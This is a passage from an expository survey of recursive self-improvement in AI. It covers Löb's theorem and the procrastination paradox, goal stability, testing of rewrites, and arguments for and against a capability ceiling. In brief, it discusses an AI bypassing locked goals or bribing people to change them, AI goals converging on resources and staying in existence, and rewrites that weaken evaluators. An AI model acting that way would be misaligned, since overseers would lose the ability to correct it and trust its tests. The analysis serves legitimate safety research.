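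No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. Given any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then sorts whatever list it receives. The new program sorts lists correctly if M finishes and never returns anything if M runs forever. A procedure that could identify every correct sorting program could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

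Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program sorts correctly. A Gödel machine also doesn't need to decide whether every rewrite is an improvement, since it can ignore the ones it can't settle. Schmidhuber concedes too much when he writes that only improvements that are "trivial" in Rice's extreme sense may be provably useful. Correct sorting is non-trivial in that sense, and it is provable for many programs. His better reply is that a real machine has a limited lifetime and meets a limited number of events, whereas Rice's theorem is about behaviour on infinitely many inputs with no time limit.

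### Approving a successor without predicting it

If a machine rewrites only its routine for pressing a lever, it may be able to prove exactly what the new routine will do. It can't do this when the rewrite produces a better thinker. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games and so had good reason to believe it was trying to win.

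In a paper announced in *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, argue that an agent must reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms. If it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. They doubt that real agents will act only on proofs, but regard proof as the best available formal model of reasoning about a mind without predicting its actions.

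Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a trusted default policy, which might be to do nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes another action, which can be a rewrite of the agent itself, along with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default.

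Suppose the suggester proposes a successor that works in the same way but has a better suggester. The agent would like to approve it by the following argument:

1. The successor will either take its default action or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its default policy.
4. Its default policy is at least as good as mine, so I can safely make the rewrite.

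The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Fallenstein and Soares assume that it can also prove the claim about default policies in step 4, but step 2 is difficult to establish.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system with computable axioms and enough arithmetic, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Write T ⊢ φ when T proves the statement φ, and write □φ for the statement, inside T, that T proves φ. Step 2 then requires T to prove □φ → φ: if T proves φ, then φ is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

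if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

In words, T can prove that its own proof of φ would be trustworthy only if it can already prove φ.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove φ. If T doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T can't produce a contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent. T together with "φ is false" therefore leads to a contradiction, so T proves φ.

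For the agent, φ is a statement such as "opening the valve is at least as good as the default action". If the successor uses the same system T, step 2 requires T to prove □φ → φ for every action the successor might consider. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, even one that wrecks the machine. A consistent agent with a sensible default can't prove this, so it can't complete step 2 and rejects an obviously safe successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

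An agent facing this obstacle can still accept individual proofs. If the successor has already written down a proof about the valve, the agent can check it line by line and reach the same conclusion. But the agent can't accept in advance all the proofs that the successor will ever find, and the Vingean principle implies that it needs to.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine faces the same obstacle. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if the proofs lead to good rewrites, and the machine can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. So Schmidhuber's example needs the same step 2.

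Fallenstein and Soares also conclude that a machine can't prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on as before. If its axioms are inconsistent, it can prove anything, so it might later prove its way to the best possible policy. It can't rule this out, because it can't prove its own consistency. But their conclusion is too sweeping. If the lever gives at most 1 point a step, and the machine can prove that any delay loses at least one press, then switching now is better than anything an inconsistent machine could do later. The machine can approve this rewrite because the maximum reward is known in advance, which is true of few real tasks.

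### The procrastination paradox

Löb's theorem shows that giving the agent an extra axiom that its own proofs are reliable makes its system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give a simple example of the harm this can do.

An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code. Pressing is the default and is worth 1. Doing nothing is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth.

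The agent considers doing nothing and reasons, "At the next step I will either press the button, which is worth 1, or do nothing because I have proved that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing. My proofs are reliable, so the result is worth at least 1 either way. Doing nothing now is therefore at least as good as pressing." This proof meets the agent's requirement, so it does nothing. It finds the same proof at every later step, so it never presses the button and the outcome is worth 0.

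Each step in this argument relies on the next one to press the button. An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom can't complete the argument, so it takes the default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A good way around the obstacle has to allow safe rewrites without letting the agent put off its task forever.

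The example also depends on the goal not penalizing delay. If a press loses 10% of its value with each step, doing nothing now can be worth at most 0.9, and an agent with true axioms can't prove that 0.9 is at least 1.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T0 be ZFC, and let each later system be the previous one plus the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent using T7 can then approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0, and this argument can't justify an eighth. Starting from T1000 allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number.

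The successors don't have to be less capable. A T6 agent might be a thousand times faster than its T7 predecessor, and it lacks only some theorems that may never matter to its work. But the number of rewrites is fixed at the start, which is a strange limit for a system meant to keep improving.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements, in which each system can trust the next. An agent can move along this sequence indefinitely, approving each step. However, the trust extends only to statements that some checkable condition holds at every time. "The robot never leaves the building" qualifies because each moment can be checked separately, but "the robot will eventually press the button" does not, because no finite period without a press would refute it.

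Fallenstein and Soares extend this method to agents that maximise a sum of future rewards, provided that later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward at each step is at most 1 and the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. After ten steps, the remaining rewards can add at most about 0.002 to the total. The agent can then turn a comparison of two infinite futures into a series of finite comparisons, each with a known limit on what it leaves out. The claim that all these comparisons hold has the required form.

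An agent could also try to get around Löb's theorem, which is about proof, by using probabilities. It might be 99.9% confident in its successor's reasoning without having proved it reliable. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaced proofs with probabilities still had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The paradox arises if an agent trusts its successor enough, with or without a proof.

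*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no reason to change it, so that it repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. The simplest agent in the paper chooses its responses to all possible situations in one enormous calculation. A rewrite could only produce outward behaviour that the agent could have chosen without it, so no rewrite can be strictly better if utility depends only on outward behaviour. But this agent has already made all its decisions and never has to trust a later one, so the result avoids the Vingean problem instead of solving it.

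Demski and colleagues' more realistic agent makes each decision when it arises and knows only the rule it will use to make later ones. To prove that this agent has no reason to rewrite itself, they have to make strong assumptions. Each rewrite may change the agent's response to only one situation and can't force further rewrites. The agent must also never underestimate how good its later choices will be, even though it doesn't know what they are. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they accept that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

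The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relax this last assumption. If the agent can misjudge the value of its later choices by up to ε, a rewrite can seem better than no rewrite by at most ε. The error carries over but doesn't grow within one decision. The agent can become fully stable only if its error shrinks to zero as it learns, for every available rewrite at once.

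These results are about an agent that doesn't rewrite itself, whereas a self-improving system needs good reasons to do so. In the proofs of Demski and colleagues, a rewrite only commits the agent in advance to actions it could have taken anyway. A rewrite that let the agent think ten times as fast would be valuable because the agent could then make choices it couldn't make before. Demski and colleagues call the missing element computational uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about conclusions that one hasn't yet had time to work out, and they offer only conjectures about how to include it.

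A more practical solution is to let the system rewrite everything except a small proof checker, which must approve each rewrite. The system never has to prove that the checker is reliable, because the designers have already decided that it is. But the system can never improve its own standards of proof or correct a mistake in the checker or its axioms.

### What stays the same while the rest changes

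All of these proposals hold something constant, such as a system of axioms or a decision rule. Most people care most about preserving the goal, because a system whose goal drifted as it became much more capable might be very good at something nobody wanted.

A Gödel machine can rewrite its own utility function, but it judges the rewrite by its current one. If the current function rewards collecting coins, a successor that prefers stamps will usually collect fewer coins, so the machine can't prove that the change is useful, and its goal stays stable. *Vingean reflection* calls an agent reflectively stable if it already thinks the way it would want to think.

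This stability has exceptions. If someone credibly offers the machine a million coins to start preferring stamps, and it expects to collect only a thousand on its own, accepting serves its present goal better. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it thinks, which they call a fairness assumption. This assumption can fail when other agents can read the machine's code, because they can respond to how it thinks.

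Demski and colleagues also point out that preserving a desirable property usually requires preserving others. An AI might avoid poisoning a river because its goal is to protect people and it can predict where the poison will go. If a rewrite preserves the goal but damages the ability to predict, the AI may still harm people. A proof that a property will last has to cover everything the property depends on.

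In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher at SingularityNET, treats the problem as one of fixed points. He doubts that designers can simply lock a goal in place, because the parts of a system that can change will often bypass the locked parts, and the system might persuade or bribe someone to change them. He proposes instead to give the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals should change.

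Goertzel describes the system by a probability distribution over its possible states and uses two theorems about applying a function F repeatedly. The contraction mapping theorem applies when F shrinks the distance between any two points to at most c times what it was, for some fixed c below 1. On a suitable space, F then has exactly one fixed point, and applying F repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. The function F(x) = 6 + 0.5x, which led to 12 from both 20 and 4, is an example with c equal to 0.5.

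Schauder's theorem requires only that F be continuous and map a convex, compact set (roughly, one without holes, gaps or infinite extent) into itself. It guarantees at least one fixed point but provides no way to find it, and applying F repeatedly may not lead there. For example, F(x) = 1 − x maps the numbers from 0 to 1 into themselves and has a fixed point at 0.5, but a system that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.8, back to 0.2, and so on forever. Goertzel therefore turns to versions of the theorem that include a search procedure for finding a point that F moves by less than a chosen amount.

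Goertzel uses contraction for goals that should settle, and either theorem for goals that may keep changing at a moderate pace. In the most flexible version, the metagoals and the measure of how far goals have moved can also change. He says he only sketches the proofs, so these are proposed theorems more than established results.

The mathematics also shows that a system's goal can become stable without remaining the original one. If F brings all possible goals closer together, systems that start with opposite goals end up with the same one. The original goal survives only if it is the fixed point. A designer would need a function that leaves the intended goal unchanged and corrects small departures from it. This requires knowing the intended goal precisely, but Goertzel calls human goals ambiguous and evolving.

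A system whose whole distribution of states has settled can't keep becoming more capable, because its capability is part of its state. For improvement to continue, the fixed point must apply only to the system's goals. A limit on the pace of change is also weak protection over many rounds, because a goal that moves by 0.01 in the same direction each round will have moved by 10 after 1,000 rounds.

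### Testing instead of proving

According to Zhang and colleagues, people who build self-improving programs have given up on proof and evaluate rewrites by statistical estimates or scores on external tests. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since the agent doesn't need a proof to accept a rewrite. For example, it can run its successor on 10,000 problems and adopt it if the results are better.

The agent then accepts some risk with each rewrite, and the risks add up. Suppose each approved rewrite has a 1% chance of doing serious harm that the tests miss. The chance of avoiding such harm is 37% over 100 rewrites and about 1 in 23,000 over 1,000. To have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites safely, the risk of each must be about 1 in 100,000. Testing to that standard is slow, because even showing with 95% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in 100,000 takes about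 300,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure.

The total risk can stay small if the system becomes more reliable quickly enough. If the chance of harm is 1% for the first rewrite and halves each time, the total never exceeds 2%, however many rewrites follow. But if the chance falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rewrites, from 1% to 0.71%, 0.58% and so on, the expected number of harmful rewrites reaches one after about 2,600 rewrites.

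These figures are based on the assumption that every harmful rewrite is permanent, which is too pessimistic for most errors. If a rewrite makes a program slower on long lists, a later test may reveal the problem and the program can restore the old version. Testing can even help with procrastination, because an agent that finds 100 postponements and no presses in its record has good reason not to trust its next self to press the button. An error in the evaluator is more dangerous. A rewrite that makes the tests less sensitive to some fault is itself less likely to be found and reversed, and every later rewrite has to pass only the weaker tests.

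A system can combine proof with testing. Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use formal logic wherever they need very high confidence in some exact property of a successor's code. A system can often prove that a rewrite leaves the test suite and the stored goal unchanged, even when nobody could prove that the rewrite makes the system more intelligent. It can then test whether the rewrite is useful with an evaluator it knows is unchanged. But an unchanged test suite still misses whatever kinds of flaws it missed at the beginning.

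## Arguments that self-improvement must reach a ceiling

Even a system with a flawless evaluator might run out of improvements to find. Yampolskiy collected arguments that every self-improving system must eventually run out, so its capability would have a ceiling, a finite level it can approach but never pass. Some of these arguments are valid, but the ceiling they imply is very high. Others, if correct, would also rule out improvements that happen every day.

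### Physical limits

Every program needs hardware, and physics limits how fast a given amount of matter can compute. Yampolskiy lists many scientists who have studied these limits, including Seth Lloyd, who calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 elementary operations a second. A current AI processor weighs a kilogram or two and performs around 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Even if each of those counts as a thousand elementary operations, its speed would have to double more than 100 times to reach Lloyd's limit. Lloyd's ideal computer turns its whole mass into energy and runs at about a billion degrees, so engineers would reach other limits much earlier.

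The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how far off the ceiling is. Yampolskiy thinks we are probably very far from it, and that a system stopping at the ceiling would still look like a superintelligence to us.

The speed of light also limits growth. After t years, a system that spreads in all directions can fill at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. If the computing speed of each cubic metre is limited, the system's total computing speed can't grow faster than t³ in the long run. This limit corresponds to an exponent p of 2/3 in the growth equation used earlier, and it rules out both a finite-time blow-up and exponential growth that lasts forever. But it wouldn't prevent decades of very fast growth on one planet, because a planet is tiny compared with the sphere the system could reach in a year.

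Yampolskiy also suggests that a machine can't produce more intelligence for the same reason that it can't produce energy from nothing. This comparison fails because the conservation of energy limits how many operations a computer can perform, but not how much a program gets done with each one. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method takes about 20 million.

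### The argument from information

Mahoney (2008) listed arguments for and against recursive self-improvement (RSI) in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to a mailing list about the future of AI. One argument against it was that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. The algorithmic complexity of a text x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them.

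As Mahoney worded it, the claim is false. Peter de Blanc's counterexample is a machine that builds a copy of itself with the model number raised by 1. All its descendants are different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original, so some descendant must be more complex than the original. The parent of the first such descendant has built a machine more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), in a reply also titled *Is there a model for RSI?*, agreed and gave the correct theorem, that a program's output can be no more complex than the program and its input together, plus a small constant.

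Mahoney later proved a bound for a whole sequence of programs. Suppose P1 outputs P2, P2 outputs P3, and so on, without any input from outside, and each program is better than the last at reaching some fixed goal. To reconstruct the nth program, we need only P1, the number n, and a short instruction to keep running each program's output until we reach the nth. Therefore

K(Pn) ≤ K(P1) + K(n) + c

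where c is the length of the instruction. In binary, n has about log₂ n digits, and a few more bits mark where the number ends. After a million rounds, the program can contain only about 20 bits more than P1 did, and after a billion rounds about 30, which is as much as four letters in a text file. Yampolskiy infers that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

However, the bound hardly depends on whether the programs improve. Fewer than 2^k descriptions are shorter than k bits, so among any 2^k different programs, at least one has a complexity of k or more. Any sequence that never repeats a program therefore reaches a complexity of about log₂ n within its first n programs, whether the programs get better, worse or merely count. De Blanc's machine gains as many bits as the best possible self-improver.

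*A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which Mahoney accepts that his definitions don't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program that gets better results when it runs for longer. For example, if the goal is to print a large number, a program that counts upwards qualifies. Mahoney then proposed to restrict the term to systems that take in no outside information after they start, which excludes machine learning, education and evolution.

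### Whether description length measures capability

A better program can be shorter than a worse one. For example, a program might predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by storing a hundred measured positions and drawing straight lines between them. A program that uses the formula for a parabola needs only the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of gravity, and its predictions are more accurate. Adding a million random bits to a program's memory greatly increases its complexity without improving it. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay that answers the information argument, points out that if the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, then a simulation of the entire universe, with every civilisation in it, has a complexity of about 500 bits. The claim that such a system can't improve much therefore relies on a measure that doesn't distinguish a cloud of gas from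 a civilisation.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A commenter on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* illustrated this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The commenter compared the program after one game of practice with the same program after 10^20 games. The two versions have nearly the same complexity because their source code differs only in the number of games to play, but only the second can play well without further practice.

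*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called epiplexity, which is the information in the model that gives the shortest description of some data when the model's computation is limited. Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, shows why the limit matters. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, because it can simulate everything that follows from them. A limited observer does better by learning which patterns travel, which stay still and what happens when they collide. That knowledge is new to the limited observer even though the rules determine it, so in this sense computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity doesn't show whether the knowledge will be useful for a particular task, so it can't serve as a measure of capability.

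The information argument is stronger when it concerns facts that nobody can deduce. If someone flips a coin and hides it, a program can't find out how it landed by building a cleverer program. The data-processing inequality makes this general. If Z is computed from Y alone, perhaps with some added randomness, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to a language model that trains on its own output. From one round to the next, the model's information about the outside world can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise. In practice some of it may disappear, which is one cause of model collapse.

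This result doesn't extend to mathematics. The ten-billionth digit of π isn't random, so by this measure it contains no information, whether or not anyone has computed it. The result also doesn't apply once the model gets new data or a correct verdict from outside.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that the share of outside data can even shrink to zero. In their simple model, each new version learns from a mixture of outside data and the previous version's output. If a quarter of the mixture comes from outside, a quarter of the remaining error disappears. Suppose the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After n rounds, the fraction of the error that remains is

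1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(n+1)

which approaches zero. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half the error remains however many rounds follow. What decides the outcome is whether the shares add up to infinity.

Zenil and colleagues say their thesis is narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. They think a self-improving system must be able to discover that it is wrong, through experiments, measurements or proof checkers, but that this doesn't require people. A laboratory run entirely by AI would meet the condition if its instruments worked. The information argument therefore limits what a sealed system can learn about the world, but few people propose building such a system.

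### What a system "can" do

Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Let R be a program that can't solve some problem X, and suppose R rewrites itself into a version that solves it. Then R solved X by rewriting itself, so it could solve X after all, which contradicts the assumption.

This proof uses "can" in two senses. In the assumption, it refers to what R's present code does when given the problem. In the conclusion, it also covers whatever any successor of R might do. If we use the narrow sense throughout, R still can't solve X after the rewrite, but its successor can, so there is no contradiction. If we use the wide sense throughout, a program that is going to rewrite itself successfully could solve X from the start, so the assumption was false.

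Suppose R needs ten hours for each of 100 problems, and its owner wants all the answers within a day. Solving them directly would take R 1,000 hours. If R first spends two hours writing a successor that needs one minute per problem, the whole job takes less than four hours. R can meet the deadline only by improving itself, so it is wrong to conclude that the improvement gained nothing.

The proof would also show that a child who can't read will never learn to. *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this type of reasoning with the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

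### Understanding a growing system

Yampolskiy suggests that a machine complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He adds that if the intelligence needed to understand a system rises exponentially with the system's complexity, a machine might understand itself at first and lose that ability as it improved.

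A system could become too complex to understand itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a system of complexity n needs an ability of 2^n to understand itself and has an ability of 100n. At a complexity of 9, it needs 512 and has 900. At 10, it needs 1,024 and has 1,000, and the shortfall grows with each further increase in complexity.

But a system rarely has to understand all of itself at once. If the system of complexity 10 consists of two independent halves of complexity 5, understanding each half requires an ability of only 32. Engineers maintain operating systems with tens of millions of lines of code, though no single engineer understands every line. This reply is weaker if the parts interact a lot, as the weights of a neural network do, because changing one part can then affect any other. Yampolskiy also worries that small errors could do no visible harm at first but build up over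 many generations until the system fails.

He also claims that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, leaving no room to record the result. That is true if the model is a complete copy of everything in memory at some moment. But a program only has to study its code, which may take up only a small part of its memory.

The evidence from human beings is mixed. Yampolskiy notes that we have access to our own DNA and still don't know how it produces intelligence. Mahoney draws the opposite conclusion because our genes contain about 10^7 bits of information and a brain can learn about 10^9, enough to hold its own genetic code a hundred times over. But someone who had memorised an entire genome might not know what any of the genes do.

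Evolution shows that trial and error can produce better successors without any self-understanding. The Munchausen obstacle could therefore make improvement slower and more resource-intensive, but it would impose a ceiling only if trial and error also stopped working.

### Judging a system more capable than the judge

Trial and error needs an evaluator, but Yampolskiy objects that no change is strictly an improvement, because every gain in one area brings a loss in another. This is too strong, since deleting a calculation whose result the program never uses saves time and makes nothing worse. Still, many changes do involve a trade-off. If one program scores 80 at chess and 60 at poker, and another scores 70 and 75, the second has the higher average, unless chess counts three times as much as poker. To judge which is better, an evaluator must decide how much each task matters, so improvement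 is real but relative to a goal.

Yampolskiy also cites the No Free Lunch theorems, according to which all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, if each of ten closed boxes is equally likely to contain a coin or not, whatever the others contain, then opening some of them reveals nothing about the rest, and no order of opening them is better than another. Programs are different because a small change to a good program is much more likely to work than a random string of characters, and a system can use this in its search.

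His other objection is that nobody knows how to test intelligence above the tester's own level, and he remarks that tests for an IQ above 200 hardly exist. This is partly because the IQ scale ranks people against one another. On the usual scale, only about one person in 76 billion would score above 200, so there is nobody to calibrate the test on. Ability can be measured in other ways. Chess programs play far better than any human, but programmers can rank them by having them play one another, and even a judge who barely plays chess can count the wins. Similarly, a computer can instantly multiply two 300-digit primes, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product, so people can check a solution they could never have found. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for all possible programs, but it doesn't rule out good tests for many useful ones.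 *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses related theorems to study the approval of modifications.

The objection is stronger when results are slow or hard to check, as when a system proposes a research programme that may take ten years to succeed. Zenil and colleagues observe that AI has made proposals very easy to produce, so the bottleneck is now deciding which of them are right. If models of the same family both write and judge the proposals, rising scores may only mean that the models agree with themselves more. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists flawed benchmarks and evaluators among the main limits on today's systems. Any ceiling from evaluation will therefore probably differ greatly between fields. It may be very high in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and much lower in fields where the only test is to wait for the results.

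### Perfect scores and impossible problems

In 2007 researchers proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A program that already plays perfectly can't get better results against a perfect opponent, however intelligent it becomes. If a score never falls and can't exceed 100, its future gains have a finite total, so they must shrink towards zero.

That is a ceiling on one task, and a system that has mastered checkers can move on to chess, then to designing medicines. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a manuscript drafted with AI assistance, likewise says that diminishing returns follow only if the ceiling stays where it is. It assumes an ultimate ceiling for a language model with fixed weights and a changing scaffold, rather than deriving one. Yampolskiy himself mentions that mathematics seems able to supply ever harder problems, in which case there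 is no hardest test to pass.

Some problems, such as determining whether any given program will finish, have no general solution at any level of intelligence. *Complexity and Intelligence* accepts that a sealed self-improving mind shouldn't be able to find the 100th Busy Beaver number, the largest number of steps a 100-state Turing machine can take before stopping. But a sealed computer with enough memory could simulate a civilisation larger than the visible universe, and that civilisation would face the same limit.

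Some problems are neither solved nor impossible, but every known method for solving them takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. If no fast method exists, Yampolskiy says, we can only solve them approximately, and better solutions will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence. This doesn't follow, because one exponential method can be far faster than another. Suppose an old method takes 2^n steps to solve a problem of size n, and a new one takes 1.2^n. In a trillion steps, the old method can solve problems up to size 39 and the new one up to size 151. A computer a thousand times as fast would raise the old method's limit only from 39 to 49.

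### A model in which self-improvement works

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, describes a simple system that improves itself. It has a finite set of programs, one of which is the target, and each program generates others with fixed probabilities. A program's score is the average number of steps it takes to reach the target from that program, so lower is better. At each step, the current program generates a candidate, which replaces it if the candidate's score is lower. Wang's example has four programs, with A as the target.

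| Program | What it generates | Average steps to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | (already the target) | 0 |
| B | A 75%, C 25% | 1.33 |
| C | A, B, C and D 25% each | 2.67 |
| D | B 58%, D 42% | 3.06 |

C would need four steps on average if it kept guessing until it generated A. It needs only 2.67 because the system switches to B whenever C generates it, and B is better at finding A. D can't generate A, but it reaches A through B. Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction implies that D could generate A from the start.

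A program's score depends on which replacements the system accepts, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang avoids this apparent circularity by working backwards from A. He gives A a score of 0, finds the program that reaches A fastest and fixes its score, then lets the others reach A through that program, and repeats this until every program has a score. He proves that the resulting scores are consistent.

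Wang then simulated sets of up to about a million (2^20) programs. The starting program was equally likely to generate any program in the set, while each of the others could generate between 10 and 100 of them. The average number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the set's size, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. Guessing alone would take about a million steps on average in the largest set. All 100 runs on one set of that size found the target.

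Wang computed the scores in advance by starting from the target, so his method can't help anyone who doesn't already know the target. The scores are like signs on every street corner giving the walking distance to the station, which let anyone get there quickly but require somebody to survey the whole city first. Wang acknowledges that computing the scores takes longer than checking every program to find the best one.

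The score also measures distance to one target, not a general ability to improve. A program that generates only A has an excellent score of 1, even if it is useless for everything else. The model has a fixed best program, so it has a ceiling by construction. The programs remember nothing of earlier steps, and a step counts the same whether it takes a second or a year. Wang considers finding a practical score an open problem and suggests judging each program by its performance on a programming task.

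His model still refutes the claim that self-improvement is logically impossible. It also suggests that the difficulty lies in evaluation, because even simple programs that generate one another at random can improve very quickly if the evaluator is perfect and uses no computation. The arguments about evaluation are therefore more serious than the proof by contradiction.

### Whether all self-improving systems become the same

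Yampolskiy's convergence theory predicts that self-improving systems will all end up with the same design, even if they start from different ones. He reasons that they will eventually reach the maximum possible intelligence. To run faster, they will then shorten their code until each is the smallest program with that intelligence. He expects this program to be a practical version of AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

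AIXI considers every program that might be producing what it observes. It gives each L-bit program a weight of 2^−L, discards those that contradict its observations, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. If it has seen 010101, a 20-bit program that alternates forever gets 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit program that prints 010101 and then only zeros. The predicting part is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce another digit.

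Yampolskiy gives several conditions under which his theory fails. Systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs all have the maximum ability, or if the systems specialise in different environments. Such specialisation is already common, and a program that designs proteins is unlikely to become like one that drives a car.

Ties for the shortest program are probably common too, because two instructions that don't affect each other can usually go in either order. The shortest program also depends on the language, because an operation that takes one instruction on one type of computer may take ten on another. Two systems with different hardware could therefore settle on different programs, each the shortest on its own machine.

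The more basic mistake is to assume that the shortest program is also the fastest. The shortest description of an expert AlphaZero may well be the original training program with an instruction to play 10^20 games, but running it before every move would take far too long. Programs often run faster because they are longer, for example when they store answers they would otherwise have to recompute. When speed, memory and energy all matter, a system has to balance them, and different systems can strike different balances, so equally capable systems need not have the same architecture. For instance, merge sort and heapsort are standard methods that both sort any list correctly in a similar number of steps, but merge sort normally needs extra memory and heapsort doesn't.

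Systems with the same architecture need not have the same goals, since two copies of AIXI with different rewards would act differently. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy argues that goals would converge too, because almost any system benefits from resources and from staying in existence. He also speculates that converged systems in distant parts of the universe would recognise one another as the same agent and work together. But that would require them to want the same final outcome, and a shared need for resources doesn't ensure this, any more than wanting the same hill leads two armies to cooperate.

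Today's language models show no clear movement towards Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, on predicting digits produced by small programs. They compared the models with a simple method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that mixes many methods and gives this one a weight of 10% always assigns a sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the simple method does, so it can never trail that method by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. All 26 models exceeded that limit. After 24 digits, the best trailed by 4.5 bits and the median model by 36.5, which means the median model gave the actual sequence a probability about 100 billion times lower than the simple method did. The three best models later levelled off, as a mixture that gave the simple method a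 smaller weight would, while others kept falling behind. Neither larger size nor further training clearly brought the models closer to Solomonoff induction. People designed these models for other purposes, so the test can't show where a long process of self-improvement would end, but it gives no support to the idea that better systems are already converging on AIXI.

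## Arguments that self-improvement accelerates

Physical limits are so distant that a system could improve enormously before reaching them. The arguments for acceleration are about how quickly it would improve. They start from Good's claim that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the premises behind this claim, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

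### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
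4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. A nuclear war could stop them, and so could a decision not to build the next system.

To support the second premise, Chalmers argues that people will probably reach AI by a method they can extend. Programmers who have built a learning program can improve it or train it for longer. Some ways of producing intelligence can't be extended like this. For example, a more exact simulation of somebody's brain won't be cleverer than that person.

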